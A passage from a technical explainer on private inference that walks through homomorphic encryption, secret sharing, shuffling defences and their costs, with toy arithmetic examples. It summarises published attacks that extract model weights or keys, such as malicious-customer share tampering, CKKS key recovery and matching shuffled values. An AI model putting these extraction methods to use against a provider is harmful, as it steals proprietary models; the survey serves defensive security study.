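These experiments all used classifiers or simple regression models, and the boundary layer would be difficult to adapt to a language model. The layer needs a small set of labels with boundaries between them, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. A 500-token reply would also use as much budget as 500 classifications. At 0.01 per token, that comes to 5, which is half of the total budget in the earlier example.

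The noise might not hinder a copier much either. Language models already choose their tokens partly at random, so the service's wording varies when two tokens are almost equally likely. Distillation still works because a substitute model can learn from either wording. To spoil the text as training material, the provider would have to make the model choose tokens to which it assigns a clearly lower probability, which would also make the answers worse for customers.

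## Running a model on encrypted data: what stays hidden

Cryptographic inference aims to hide a model's calculations while still returning its usual answers, whereas adding noise protects a model only by making its answers worse. The two main cryptographic methods are homomorphic encryption (HE) and secure multi-party computation (MPC), and many systems combine them.

### One query through homomorphic encryption

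Suppose a hospital wants the mole company's opinion without revealing the patient's measurements. To avoid decimals, the company multiplies its formula for how far "refer" leads "check again" by ten, which gives 4*d* + 3*b* − 40. For the mole 8 millimetres wide with a border score of 4, the result should be 4.

A toy scheme shows the principle, though its numbers are far too small to be secure. The hospital chooses a secret key, 10,007. To encrypt a number below 100, it adds a random multiple of the key and some noise, which is a small random multiple of 100.

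1. The hospital encrypts 8 as 523 × 10,007 + 200 + 8 = 5,233,869, and 4 as 318 × 10,007 + 100 + 4 = 3,182,330. It alone holds the key and the measurements, while the company holds the weights.
2. The hospital sends the two encrypted numbers. The company now has them next to its weights but cannot read them without the key.
3. The company calculates 4 × 5,233,869 + 3 × 3,182,330 − 40 = 30,482,426. This is the encrypted result, which the company cannot read either.
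4. The hospital divides the result by the key and keeps the remainder, 1,104. It divides that by 100 and keeps the remainder, 4. Only the hospital knows the answer.

The noise grows during the calculation, here from 200 and 100 to 1,100, and decryption fails once noise and message together exceed the key. Multiplying the two encrypted measurements would give 208 × 104 = 21,632, which the hospital would decrypt as 18 instead of 32. Real schemes allow several multiplications in a row before the server has to run bootstrapping, a slow procedure that reduces the noise without decrypting anything.

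*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for a language model with eight billion weights. The customer's computer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts those lists. It sends them with evaluation keys, which let the server compute on the encrypted lists but not decrypt them. The server holds the weights unencrypted and returns an encrypted result. To look up the tokens, the customer needs a copy of one table of the model's weights. This is harmless for a public model such as Llama 3, but the owner of a confidential model would be giving part of it away.

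HE in this form protects the hospital but not necessarily the company. In the toy scheme, the hospital can work out the weights from a single answer. Dividing 30,482,426 by the key gives 3,046 and a remainder that contains 11 hundreds of noise. The hospital chose the multiples 523 and 318 and the noise values 2 and 1, so it knows that 523*w*₁ + 318*w*₂ = 3,046 and 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 11, which it can solve to get *w*₁ = 4 and *w*₂ = 3.

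To prevent this, a provider has to mix fresh randomness into the encrypted result before returning it. Cryptographers call the resulting property circuit privacy. Fan and colleagues did not need it, because the weights are public in their security model.

### One query through secret sharing

MPC systems often use additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random parts, called shares, that add up to it. In arithmetic modulo 17, where numbers start again at 0 after 16, a company can split the weight 5 into 12 and 10, because 12 + 10 = 22 and 22 − 17 = 5. It gives each share to a different server. The server that holds 12 learns nothing about the weight, since the other share could make it any number from 0 to 16.

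To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each server multiplies its share by 3. One gets 36, which is 2 modulo 17, and the other gets 30, which is 13. The results add up to 15, the product of 5 and 3, though neither server held the 5. But anyone who receives the 15 and knows that the input was 3 can divide 15 by 3 to find the weight.

Multiplication takes more work when the input is secret too. The product then includes terms that neither server can calculate alone, because they combine one server's share of the weight with the other's share of the input. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* describes the usual solution, a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product. The servers receive shares of all three in advance.

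If the triple is 7, 9 and 12 (63 modulo 17), the servers jointly reveal the differences 5 − 7 = 15 and 3 − 9 = 11, both modulo 17. These look random because neither server has the 7 or the 9. The product is 12 + 15 × 9 + 11 × 7 + 15 × 11 = 389, which is 15 modulo 17. Each server calculates its part of that sum from its own shares. Each triple is safe to use only once, so a large model needs an enormous number of them.

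In many systems the two parties are the customer and the provider. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, in *MUSE*, a set of conference slides, follow a query through such a protocol:

1. The customer holds the input and the provider holds the weights. Nobody holds a key that opens everything, because the shares do that job.
2. The two parties calculate the first linear layer together. Each ends up with one share of its output, which neither can read.
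3. They run a joint protocol for the nonlinear step, such as ReLU, and again each holds one share of the result.
4. They repeat this for the remaining layers. The input stays with the customer and the weights stay with the provider.
5. The provider sends its final share to the customer, who adds the two shares and reads the prediction. The provider does not learn it.

In another design, the customer sends shares of the input to several servers, which also hold shares of the model's weights. The servers calculate with these shares and return shares of the answer. This is secure only if the servers never pool their shares, because anyone who sees all the shares of a weight can work out the weight.

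### Why softmax is harder than a matrix product

A matrix product consists of multiplications and additions, which HE and MPC can carry out directly. Softmax also needs exponentials and a division. Language models use softmax at the end and inside every layer, where it sets how much each token influences the others. They also contain normalisation steps, which divide by a square root.

An HE system has to replace these functions with polynomials, which need only multiplication and addition. The polynomial 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 approximates *e*ˣ well when *x* is close to zero, but with the mole's logits of −1.2, 2.2 and 2.6 it produces probabilities of 4, 43 and 53 per cent instead of 1, 40 and 59. A longer polynomial would be more accurate but would need more multiplications, each of which adds noise.

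Fan and colleagues give a bound on the polynomial's length that grows in proportion to the range of inputs it has to cover. In language models, a few internal values are far larger than the rest, so every value needs a longer polynomial that covers the wider range. Fan and colleagues' system reduces the range by placing a fixed piece of text before the prompt and by rotating the internal values, which spreads the large ones over many positions. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the softmax inside the layers with a simpler function.

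The customer may therefore get answers from a slightly different model. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running transformers, the design behind most language models, privately in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. Forty systems approximated the original model, 14 modified it, and only seven ran it exactly.

Comparisons are particularly difficult in MPC. Modulo 17, a system can use 9 to 16 to represent −8 to −1 and leave 0 to 8 unchanged. The shares 12 and 10 then both represent negative numbers, although the weight they encode together is positive. ReLU's output depends on whether its input is positive, and neither party can tell this from its own share, so the parties have to find out through a protocol that takes many rounds of messages.

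*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which nonlinear steps took 75 to 90 per cent of the total time. *Accelerating ReLU for MPC-Based Private Inference with a Communication-Efficient Sign Estimation* examines one system in which ReLU alone accounted for over 93 per cent of the overhead. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to run the nonlinear steps outside the encryption, and some of the weakest systems do this.

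### Three arrangements called private inference

A system that calls itself private may hide the customer's input, the provider's weights, or both from a company that only supplies the computers.

| What the system hides | Who can read the weights | Who can read the input | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input from the provider | The provider, and perhaps the public | The customer | The customer |
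| The weights from the customer | The provider | The customer, and the provider unless the system also hides the input | The customer, and the provider unless the system also hides the answer |
| Both from a host | The provider | The customer | The customer |

The Llama 3 system hides only the input. ENSI is meant to hide the input from the provider and the weights from the customer. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 49 are claimed to protect both.

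An ordinary online service keeps its weights from customers by never sending them out. Cryptographic inference creates a new risk for the weights, because it involves the customer's computer in the calculation or returns encrypted numbers that depend on the weights. A provider who adopts it to reassure customers about their data therefore has to check that it doesn't weaken the model's existing protection.

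Neither arrangement between a customer and a provider hides the model from a cloud company that hosts it. In ENSI, the weights are unencrypted on the server, so whoever controls the server can copy them. To hide the weights from the host, the provider must either rely on secure hardware or encrypt or secret-share the weights as well, which makes every multiplication take more computation.

Das and colleagues explain that systems that hide a model's weights usually still reveal its architecture, the dimensions of each layer and the length of the input. In the MPC systems that Li and colleagues describe, both parties need to know the architecture to carry out their parts of the protocol, so a provider that has never published its model's design would have to disclose it to every customer. The number of tokens and the volume of traffic can also leak, so a provider may see that a hospital's documents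 have become longer even though it can't read them.

### The answer is still readable

A mole classifier that returns three logits can be copied with the same three queries whether or not it runs on encrypted data. Distillation also still works, because the customer decrypts the output text and can train a substitute model on it. Encryption cannot prevent this copying because paying customers must be able to read the answers.

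Research on program obfuscation explains why a better protocol would not help. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can understand its code but it still does the same thing. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues describe an ideal called a virtual black box in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, revised from a 2001 paper). Someone who holds the obfuscated code should learn only what they could learn by running the program and looking at its outputs.

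Hiding a function's code cannot keep the function secret if queries are enough to learn it. For example, an obfuscator could turn the formula 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1 into ten thousand lines of unreadable code and meet the ideal perfectly, but an attacker could still run the code three times and solve for the weights. The ideal would even allow the obfuscator to print the formula openly, because an attacker could learn it from three queries anyway.

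Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can reach the ideal for every program, even when queries reveal practically nothing. In simplified form, their proof constructs a program that returns a secret number *B* if its input is another secret number *A*, and zero otherwise. A companion program takes any program's code and answers "yes" if that code turns *A* into *B*, and "no" otherwise. An attacker who can only send queries will almost never guess *A*, so they see only zeros and "no" answers. An attacker who has the first program's code, however well disguised, can feed it to the companion and get a "yes". The result leaves open whether obfuscators could protect large classes of more ordinary programs.

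The impossibility of virtual black-box obfuscation does not apply to HE or MPC when the provider keeps the weights, because the customer never receives a program to run alone. If the protocol is sound, the customer learns only the model's answers, as such obfuscation was meant to ensure. Query-based attacks need only those answers, so even a perfect protocol does not prevent them.

An encrypted service may also reveal more than an ordinary one. A language model chooses the next token by comparing its scores for all possible tokens or sampling from them, and comparisons take a lot of computation under encryption. If the designers leave this step to the customer, the customer decrypts a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers had to reconstruct these scores piece by piece to recover the last layer of OpenAI models. Some systems avoid the problem by finding the highest score under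 encryption. The ENSI paper credits an earlier system, NEXUS, with a way to do this.

### What the provider can no longer see

Encryption can also make copying a model harder to detect. Anthropic says it found distillation campaigns partly through repeated prompts aimed at the same abilities. A provider cannot recognise suspicious prompts if they are encrypted. It can still see which account sent them, when and how often they were sent, and how the account was paid for, so it can still limit queries and search for linked accounts.

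The same difficulty applies to filters for dangerous requests. A provider could run the filter under encryption, but with HE only the customer could decrypt its verdict. Under MPC, the parties could agree to reveal a single warning to the provider. The customer would have to accept that this warning discloses some information about the prompt, and the provider would need a way to stop the customer from falsifying it.

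The provider cannot easily check whether a query is a plausible input. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, point out that customers of SAFHIRE, an encrypted image service, can submit any numbers they like. This makes it easier to carry out attacks that need smaller changes to an input than ordinary image files allow. A customer could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden input obeys certain rules without revealing it, but none of the schemes Kim and Lee examined requires one.

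Encryption can also hide theft by a host. *SONNI*, by Sperling and Kulkarni, considers a server that runs the provider's model and encrypts its results for the customer. A dishonest server could put the model's weights in the reply instead of the answer. The provider could not detect this because it would see only an encrypted message. If the provider could decrypt replies to inspect them, it would also learn the customer's results.

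### Customers who break the rules

Many MPC protocols guarantee that the customer learns only the answer, but only if the customer is semi-honest, meaning that they follow every step. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a customer who cheats can learn the model's weights.

The attack uses the shares that the customer holds between layers. Consider a neuron that calculates 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1 for the input (0, 2). The result is −3, which ReLU would normally replace with zero. The customer and the provider hold shares that add up to −3. If the customer secretly adds 100 to their share, the total becomes 97, which passes through ReLU unchanged. The customer then subtracts 100, and the −3 continues into the next layer. By doing this for every neuron, the customer removes the nonlinear steps and turns the network into a set of linear equations.

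Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that the attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses answers alone. Srinivasan and colleagues state in their slides that it recovers the weights perfectly and has worked on networks 100 times deeper than those in the earlier research.

Muse proposes a protocol of the same name as a remedy, which makes the customer prove that each share is unchanged. The provider attaches a tag to each share, computed with a secret. For a share of 12, the tag could be 6 × 12 + 2 = 74, which is 6 modulo 17, where only the provider knows the multiplier 6 and the added 2. A customer who changes the share to 13 needs the tag 12 and has to guess it. A guess succeeds fairly often with 17 possible tags, but real systems use vastly more. The customer receives the data needed for the next nonlinear step only if the tag is correct.

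Muse took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long to answer a query as a similar protocol for semi-honest customers, and used 1.4 times as much communication. These figures exclude a preparation phase where most of the extra work happens. *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, later achieved the same kind of protection with at least 23 times less communication than Muse.

Customers can also cheat in systems that use HE for the linear layers and MPC for the rest. In *SEEK* (2022), the attacker shifts internal values in such a system and checks whether the final answer changes. According to Kim and Lee's summary, the attack recovered the 11.7 million weights of an image network to within about 0.03 per cent. It needed roughly half a billion queries, so a provider that counts queries would have a good chance of noticing it.

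The proofs behind these protocols assume that customers are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol, so the attacks do not contradict the proofs. But the attacks make that assumption look unwise for a public service, where customers are numerous and can be anonymous. Of the 62 systems in the review by Das and colleagues, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four deal with malicious ones. Protection such as Muse's limits a cheating customer to ordinary query access, but the customer can still use that access to train a substitute model.

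### When a decrypted result reveals the key

The Llama 3 system and ENSI both use CKKS, an HE scheme for approximate arithmetic. CKKS suits machine learning because it handles decimals efficiently, but leaves part of the noise in the decrypted result as a small error. Li and Micciancio (2020) found that this error can reveal the secret key.

In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 97, suppose the key is 7 and the message is 30. The encrypted message is a pair of numbers. The first, 12, is random. The second is 12 × 7 plus the message plus an error of 1, which makes 115, or 18 modulo 97. Decryption gives 31, close enough to 30 for most purposes.

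Anyone who knows both the pair and the decrypted 31 can recover the key. Subtracting 31 from 18 gives 84 modulo 97, and dividing that by 12 gives the key, 7. With the exact message, 30, the same steps would give 96, which is the wrong key. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, each protected by its own error, so an attacker who receives exact results cannot simply try every possible error.

The attack is passive: the attacker only observes and breaks no rules. Li and Micciancio tested it on four major open-source libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE) and usually recovered the whole key quickly. CKKS met the standard definition of security, but that definition covers only attackers who see encrypted data and never a decrypted result.

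A hospital is exposed to this attack only if someone else gets both a decrypted result and its encrypted version. For instance, if the hospital sends the exact scores back to the provider to query a diagnosis, the provider, which already has the encrypted scores, could recover the key and read every measurement encrypted with it. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* gives the example of several organisations that encrypt their data with a common key and receive a model trained on all of it. One of them could use the model to recover the key and decrypt the others' data.

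The main countermeasure is to add enough extra noise to a decrypted result before sharing it. Li, Micciancio and two other researchers proved this secure in 2022, according to Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024). The noise makes the result less precise, and the amount needed depends on the calculation. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) describe "a lot of confusion" about how to configure CKKS safely. An implementation of an exact scheme can also leak its key in a similar way if it sometimes decrypts incorrectly.

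### Shuffling instead of encrypting

Nonlinear steps are so slow under encryption that some systems let the customer compute them unencrypted. The provider computes the linear layers under encryption, and the customer decrypts the values in between. Li and colleagues say this can make a language model run tens of times faster. But a customer who sees the numbers entering and leaving a linear layer can solve for its weights, so the provider shuffles the numbers before the customer decrypts them. The nonlinear function ReLU applies the same operation to each number, so the provider can undo the shuffling afterwards.

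Shuffling changes the positions of the numbers but not their values. Designers argued that nobody could guess the order, because a list of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders and a language model's lists are longer. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to guess, because they can match the values from similar queries. If one query produces 0.31, −1.20 and 2.05 in some order and a very similar query produces −1.20001, 2.05002 and 0.31001, the attacker can easily see which numbers belong together.

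The attacker obtains such similar queries by sending the same prompt repeatedly. MPC systems store decimals as large whole numbers and shorten them after each multiplication, which introduces a random error in the last digit. The error is small enough that the lists can still be matched, but it makes them slightly different, so each one provides a new equation for the weights. The attacker recovers the weights in a shuffled order, which does not affect the copy's answers as long as successive layers use matching orders. A semi-honest customer can do all of this, because repeating a prompt doesn't violate the protocol.

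Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small language models, using about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimate the cost at under a dollar, based on OpenAI's prices for very short answers. Encrypted inference takes far more computation than an ordinary query, so a real provider would probably charge more.

The table gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower number means better predictions.

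| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Copy from recovered weights | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after brief further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The small errors in the recovered weights made the copies clearly worse, but at most six minutes of training repaired nearly all of the damage. Similar perplexity doesn't prove that a copy gives the same answers as the original. The researchers say that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow, so the result does not show that an attacker could copy a model with hundreds of billions of weights this way.

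Das and colleagues cite this attack as one of several severe attacks in 2026 on schemes that rely on shuffling or on splitting a model between computers, without conventional cryptographic protection. Customers' data can leak from shuffled values too. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a scheme that shuffles the values a language model stores about earlier parts of a conversation. After calibration for each model and configuration, the attack recovered all 359,936 tokens, although not always their positions.

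Kim and Lee attacked SAFHIRE and similar schemes with a few simple inputs. Against the mole classifier, an attacker would first send a diameter and border score of zero, and the service would return the formulas' constants, 4, 1 and −3, in a random order. An input of (1, 0) would return 3.5, 1.1 and −2.5, and (0, 1) would return 3.7, 1.1 and −2.6. With so few numbers, the attacker can guess from their sizes which belong to the same formula and reconstruct the formulas. In a large layer the numbers are too close together for that, so the attacker is only guaranteed to get a sorted list of values for each input. These lists are still enough to identify a model, trace which model it was adapted from, and improve other extraction attacks.

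A layer with *d* inputs requires *d* + 1 queries. Kim and Lee used 5,712 queries to recover, without errors, the lists for all 21 linear layers of an image network with 270,000 weights. They cite about 370,000 to 3 million queries for the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on smaller networks, though that attack recovers the weights themselves.

SAFHIRE's designers argued that the encryption noise, combined with the shuffling, provided differential privacy. Kim and Lee object that this guarantee would limit how well an attacker can distinguish two inputs to the same model, whereas stealing the model requires distinguishing two sets of weights. The noise is also too small to hide the true values. These lie at fixed steps, and the noise must be less than half a step for an honest customer to decrypt them correctly, so an attacker can remove it by rounding to the nearest step. When Kim and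 Lee increased the noise enough to stop the attack, the network's answers were no longer useful.

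## What encrypted inference costs on current models

Encrypted inference works on language models with several billion weights, but producing one token can take minutes. Published speeds are a poor guide to a provider's costs because research teams measure different things under different conditions. Das and colleagues audited the results of 62 systems for running transformers privately and projected what four of them would cost on larger models.

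### How far published speeds can be compared

The auditors recorded the conditions behind each system's main result, then compared every pair of systems on eight points: what the systems hide, whom they guard against, what kind of model they run, how closely they follow the original model, which costs they count, whether they average over many queries, what network they use, and whether they report enough detail. Two results are directly comparable only if they match on all eight. If information is missing but no known point conflicts, the question remains open.

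Of the 1,891 pairs of papers, 395 ran the same kind of model. Requiring similar fidelity to the original model left 277, and also requiring a matching threat model, protected secrets and overheads counted left 58. Only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, passed every check, because one team had rebuilt the other's system. The two papers still differ on whether the total time includes preparatory work on the customer's computer.

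Better reporting alone would not solve the problem. Even if every missing detail had matched, only 93 pairs (about 5 per cent) would have been comparable. Most pairs conflict outright, often because one system requires customers to trust an extra party and the other does not.

The audit relied on human judgement, so Das and colleagues had a language model extract the same information independently. The model's output matched the recorded values 70 per cent of the time. After checking the disagreements against the papers, the auditors corrected 40 of 992 entries. They also repeated the analysis with both stricter and looser classifications, and the number of comparable pairs never exceeded 93.

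Cryptographic improvements contributed to the speedups in 49 of the 62 papers, but were never the only cause. Smaller models, rougher approximations, faster hardware or narrower definitions of overhead also contributed, so a claimed speedup can mislead a buyer.

### The 13-billion-weight limit

The largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) that researchers had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. They have not run a larger one since, while the largest public models have passed a trillion weights.

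Two newer systems handle larger models, but with compromises. CryptoMoE runs a model with 16.4 billion weights but uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE runs a model with 70 billion weights but encrypts only part of the calculation. SIGMA's reported time for its record 13-billion-weight model leaves out preparation, so it understates the total. Because 55 of the 62 systems assume semi-honest parties, most published figures don't include the overhead of protecting against malicious ones.

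### Projected costs for larger models

Das and colleagues estimated the resources needed to produce a single token from models with 70 and 405 billion weights. SIGMA had been tested on models of several sizes, so they could fit a curve in which resource use grows as a power of the number of weights. For the size of the keys that SIGMA prepares in advance, the exponent is 0.72. Going from 13 to 70 billion weights therefore multiplies key size by (70/13)^0.72, or about 3.4, from 419 gigabytes to 1.4 terabytes. The other three projections each start from one measured model and assume that computing time grows in proportion to model size.

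| System and conditions | Published, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer who prepares keys; GPUs; preparation time left out | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds, plus 1.4 TB of keys | 384 seconds, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA: three parties; very fast local network; reading the prompt left out | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
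| BumbleBee: two parties; ordinary processors | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: HE on four A100 GPUs; average over a batch of 32 | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS: one query alone | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

The last two columns are extrapolations. A model with 70 billion weights is five times as large as the largest one measured, and a model with 405 billion is 31 times as large. The auditors predicted SIGMA's time at 13 billion weights from its smaller models to within 7.7 per cent. Projections from a single measurement are less certain. If PUMA's time grew with the 0.8 power of model size instead of in proportion to it, the projected 27 minutes would become 17, and with the 1.2 power it would become 43. A memory limit or a change in encryption settings could also break the trend, so the table is best read as a guide to orders of magnitude.

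An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token on one GPU machine, so Das and colleagues put the slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 500-token reply takes 25 seconds. At the projected speeds, the same reply would take 16 hours with SIGMA and nearly seven weeks with BumbleBee.

### Preparation, bandwidth and batching

SIGMA looks fast because the dealer does much of the work before the query arrives. Sending 1.4 terabytes of keys over a local network at 9.4 gigabits per second would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the 115-second calculation. If each token needed a new set of keys, a 500-token reply would use 700 terabytes.

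MPC systems are also limited by connection speed. With a 70-billion-weight model, SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee would exchange between 18 and 58 gigabytes for each token. On a 100-megabit connection, transferring that data alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token.

NEXUS avoids most of this traffic by using HE, but its better figure, 7.6 minutes per query, depends on batching. One encrypted message can hold thousands of numbers, so the server can process 32 queries together in about the time it takes to process one. That time is about four hours, which is divided by 32 to get the 7.6 minutes, so each customer would still wait about four hours. This may suit a bank processing thousands of documents overnight, but it is too slow for a conversation.

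### Speeds measured in 2026

Newer systems based mainly on HE have produced faster results on smaller models. Fan and colleagues timed one pass of their encrypted Llama 3 8B over a whole prompt. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, generated text from the same model with an encrypted cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the server doesn't have to recalculate them. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran all of text generation on the server, including the choice of each token, but used GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model.

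| | Task | Hardware | Time | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B reads a 128-token prompt | One H100 GPU | 366 seconds | Perplexity of 12.79 instead of 12.67, measured without encryption |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B generates one token; 64-token prompt, 512 tokens in total | One A100 GPU | 97 seconds | Perplexity of 8.83 with and without approximation |
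| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small generates one token after about 32 others | One H100 GPU | 544 seconds, after 4,630 for the prompt | None for language quality, because the weights were random |

Fan and colleagues gained much of their speed by organising the data better. The same calculation took 1,652 seconds with an older layout, and the server used most of the time it spent on matrix products to convert weights into the form that CKKS requires. With the new layout, the server can convert a weight once and use it for several parts of the prompt. Their 366-second figure excludes the work on the customer's computer. They also cite a system that ran Llama 2 7B in 85 seconds on eight GPUs with a prompt of 4,096 tokens, but it encrypted only the last 128 tokens.

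Yu and colleagues calculated their 97 seconds by adding separate timings of about 3 seconds for each of the model's 32 layers. The converted weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a complete run might need more hardware or extra time to load the weights. According to Kanpak and Unat, this system receives each new token from outside the encrypted calculation.

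In Kanpak and Unat's system, the customer sends a prompt, goes offline and collects the encrypted reply later. The first token arrives after 1.29 hours, and the rest follow at 6.6 tokens per hour. Letting the customer choose each token would save only 2.2 per cent of the server's time and would require the customer to stay connected for hours. The customer has to set the length of the reply in advance because the server can't detect when the model has finished.

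Kanpak and Unat project at least 1,569 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B, 16 times the figure from Yu and colleagues for the same model on an older GPU. The two teams arrange the data differently and count different steps, so the gap doesn't show how much faster one design would be under equal conditions.

All three systems keep the weights unencrypted on the server, so none of them hides the model from a cloud host.

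### What approximation does to the answers

The polynomials that approximate functions such as softmax under HE are accurate only within a chosen range. Fan and colleagues chose their ranges by running sample text through the model and widening the observed limits by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still push a value outside the range, and the server would not detect this because the value is encrypted.

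Within the range, a designer can trade accuracy for speed. Fan and colleagues added random errors to each function to see how much error the model could tolerate, then used simpler polynomials where the errors did little harm. For one function, this reduced the sum of the polynomials' degrees (their highest powers) across all layers from 2,048 to 736. Perplexity was 12.79 with either set. However, they tested only 1,016 tokens and left the encrypted model's perplexity blank in their paper.

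Yu and colleagues approximated Llama 3 8B without retraining it. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the approximated model scored 71.6 per cent and the original scored 71.3 per cent. Both teams' results suggest that careful approximation need not make a model noticeably worse on average.

Encrypted inference can still change individual answers. Kanpak and Unat tested nanoGPT, a small model that writes one character at a time, with 13 prompts of different lengths. The encrypted model chose the same tokens as the unencrypted one for 12 prompts, but a different first token for the other. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order. The change may be acceptable in ordinary prose but could matter in a dosage or a line of code, and every later token depends on the ones before it. Because the model's weights were random, the test doesn't show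 how often this would happen in a trained model.

Other developers change the design of the model and retrain it. In *FESC*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a design that reads text in sequence and updates a running summary. A transformer compares every token with every other, so a text 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons, while Mamba needs only 16 times as much computation. They then fine-tuned the model with the approximations in place and report nearly the same accuracy on long documents as without encryption.

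Retraining can restore accuracy without restoring fidelity, so a provider can't assume that safety or fairness tests of the original model still apply. The provider also has to maintain two models if other customers still use the original.

### Where the cost is bearable

Encryption is most practical for small models and short answers. The mole classifier needs only a few multiplications per score. A classifier also runs only once per input, whereas a language model runs once for every token it generates. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) also consider HE workable for a small classifier but not for a chat model. They only simulated their encrypted options, so their judgement is weak evidence on speed.

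Offline work on sensitive documents is another plausible use. The system by Zhu and colleagues processed a document of 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one A100 GPU, or 36 minutes on four. A law firm could accept either time if it didn't need the results until the next morning. With many documents, four GPUs could process about 74 a day if each worked on a separate document, compared with 40 if all four worked on the same one.

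Homomorphic encryption is already in everyday use for narrow lookups. Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup, for example, uses it to let an iPhone check an incoming number against a company's database without revealing the number to the company. The server searches a table, which takes far less computation than running a language model.

Customers who want a capable chat model can instead remove sensitive details before sending a prompt. Agyemang and colleagues used a model on the user's computer to answer easy requests, and redacted and rephrased the rest. In their tests on invented data, 0.6 per cent of the marked personal details still reached the provider in whole or in part, as did 31.3 per cent of the sensitive items in company code. This approach takes much less computation than encryption, but it relies on a program to recognise what is sensitive.

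### The case for specialised hardware

People who expect faster chips to close the gap can cite tests by Yu and colleagues, in which a GPU ran the same calculation 158 times faster than a powerful server processor. HE also suits specialised chips because it repeats a few kinds of arithmetic on very long lists of numbers, in an order known in advance. Kanpak and Unat cite several accelerator designs, including CraterLake and ARK, although some accelerators exist only in simulation. Another 158-fold improvement would reduce the 97 seconds per token to 0.6 seconds, which is fast enough for short replies.

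A chip would have to speed up the whole calculation to achieve that. Kanpak and Unat's GPT-2 system performs 1,072 bootstraps per token, each taking about 0.37 seconds. Even if bootstrapping took no time, the other steps would still take about 150 seconds. Adding GPUs helps little, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. On nanoGPT, using two or four GPUs instead of one shortened the time per token by only 11 to 13 per cent.

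Faster chips would do little for MPC systems that spend most of their time sending data, but they could plausibly make HE usable for models with a few billion weights, especially if software also keeps improving. Making HE usable for models with a trillion weights would be much harder, because they would need more memory than any single chip has today and, if dense, more than a hundred times as much computation per token as Llama 3 8B.

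## Encrypted weights and protected hardware

Homomorphic encryption (HE) and secure multi-party computation (MPC) keep a model's weights hidden during computation, but they are too slow for most services. Most developers rely on ordinary encryption, which protects the weights only until a program decrypts them for use. Some also use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of hardware that protects the weights during use.

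### Where ordinary encryption ends

Suppose the mole company puts its classifier in a phone app. The file with the nine weights passes through four stages:

- **Storage.** The company keeps the file encrypted on its server. A thief who copies the disk but not the key gets unreadable bytes.
- **Transfer.** The file travels to the phone over an encrypted connection, so nobody on the network can read it.
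- **Loading.** The app decrypts the file and puts the nine numbers into the phone's memory.
- **Use.** The processor multiplies the diameter by 0.5 and the border score by 0.4. It needs the actual numbers for this.

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights when an app loads them. Using a longer key or encrypting the file twice doesn't help, because the app holds or fetches whatever keys it needs to decrypt the file. The phone's owner can wait for the app to finish decrypting the weights and then read them from memory. A cloud host can do the same to a model on its servers.

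### Models inside phone apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how often this happens. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. To identify encrypted models, they measured how unpredictable each file's bytes were, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost 8, while most ordinary model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The models in 602 of the 1,468 apps (41 per cent) were not encrypted.

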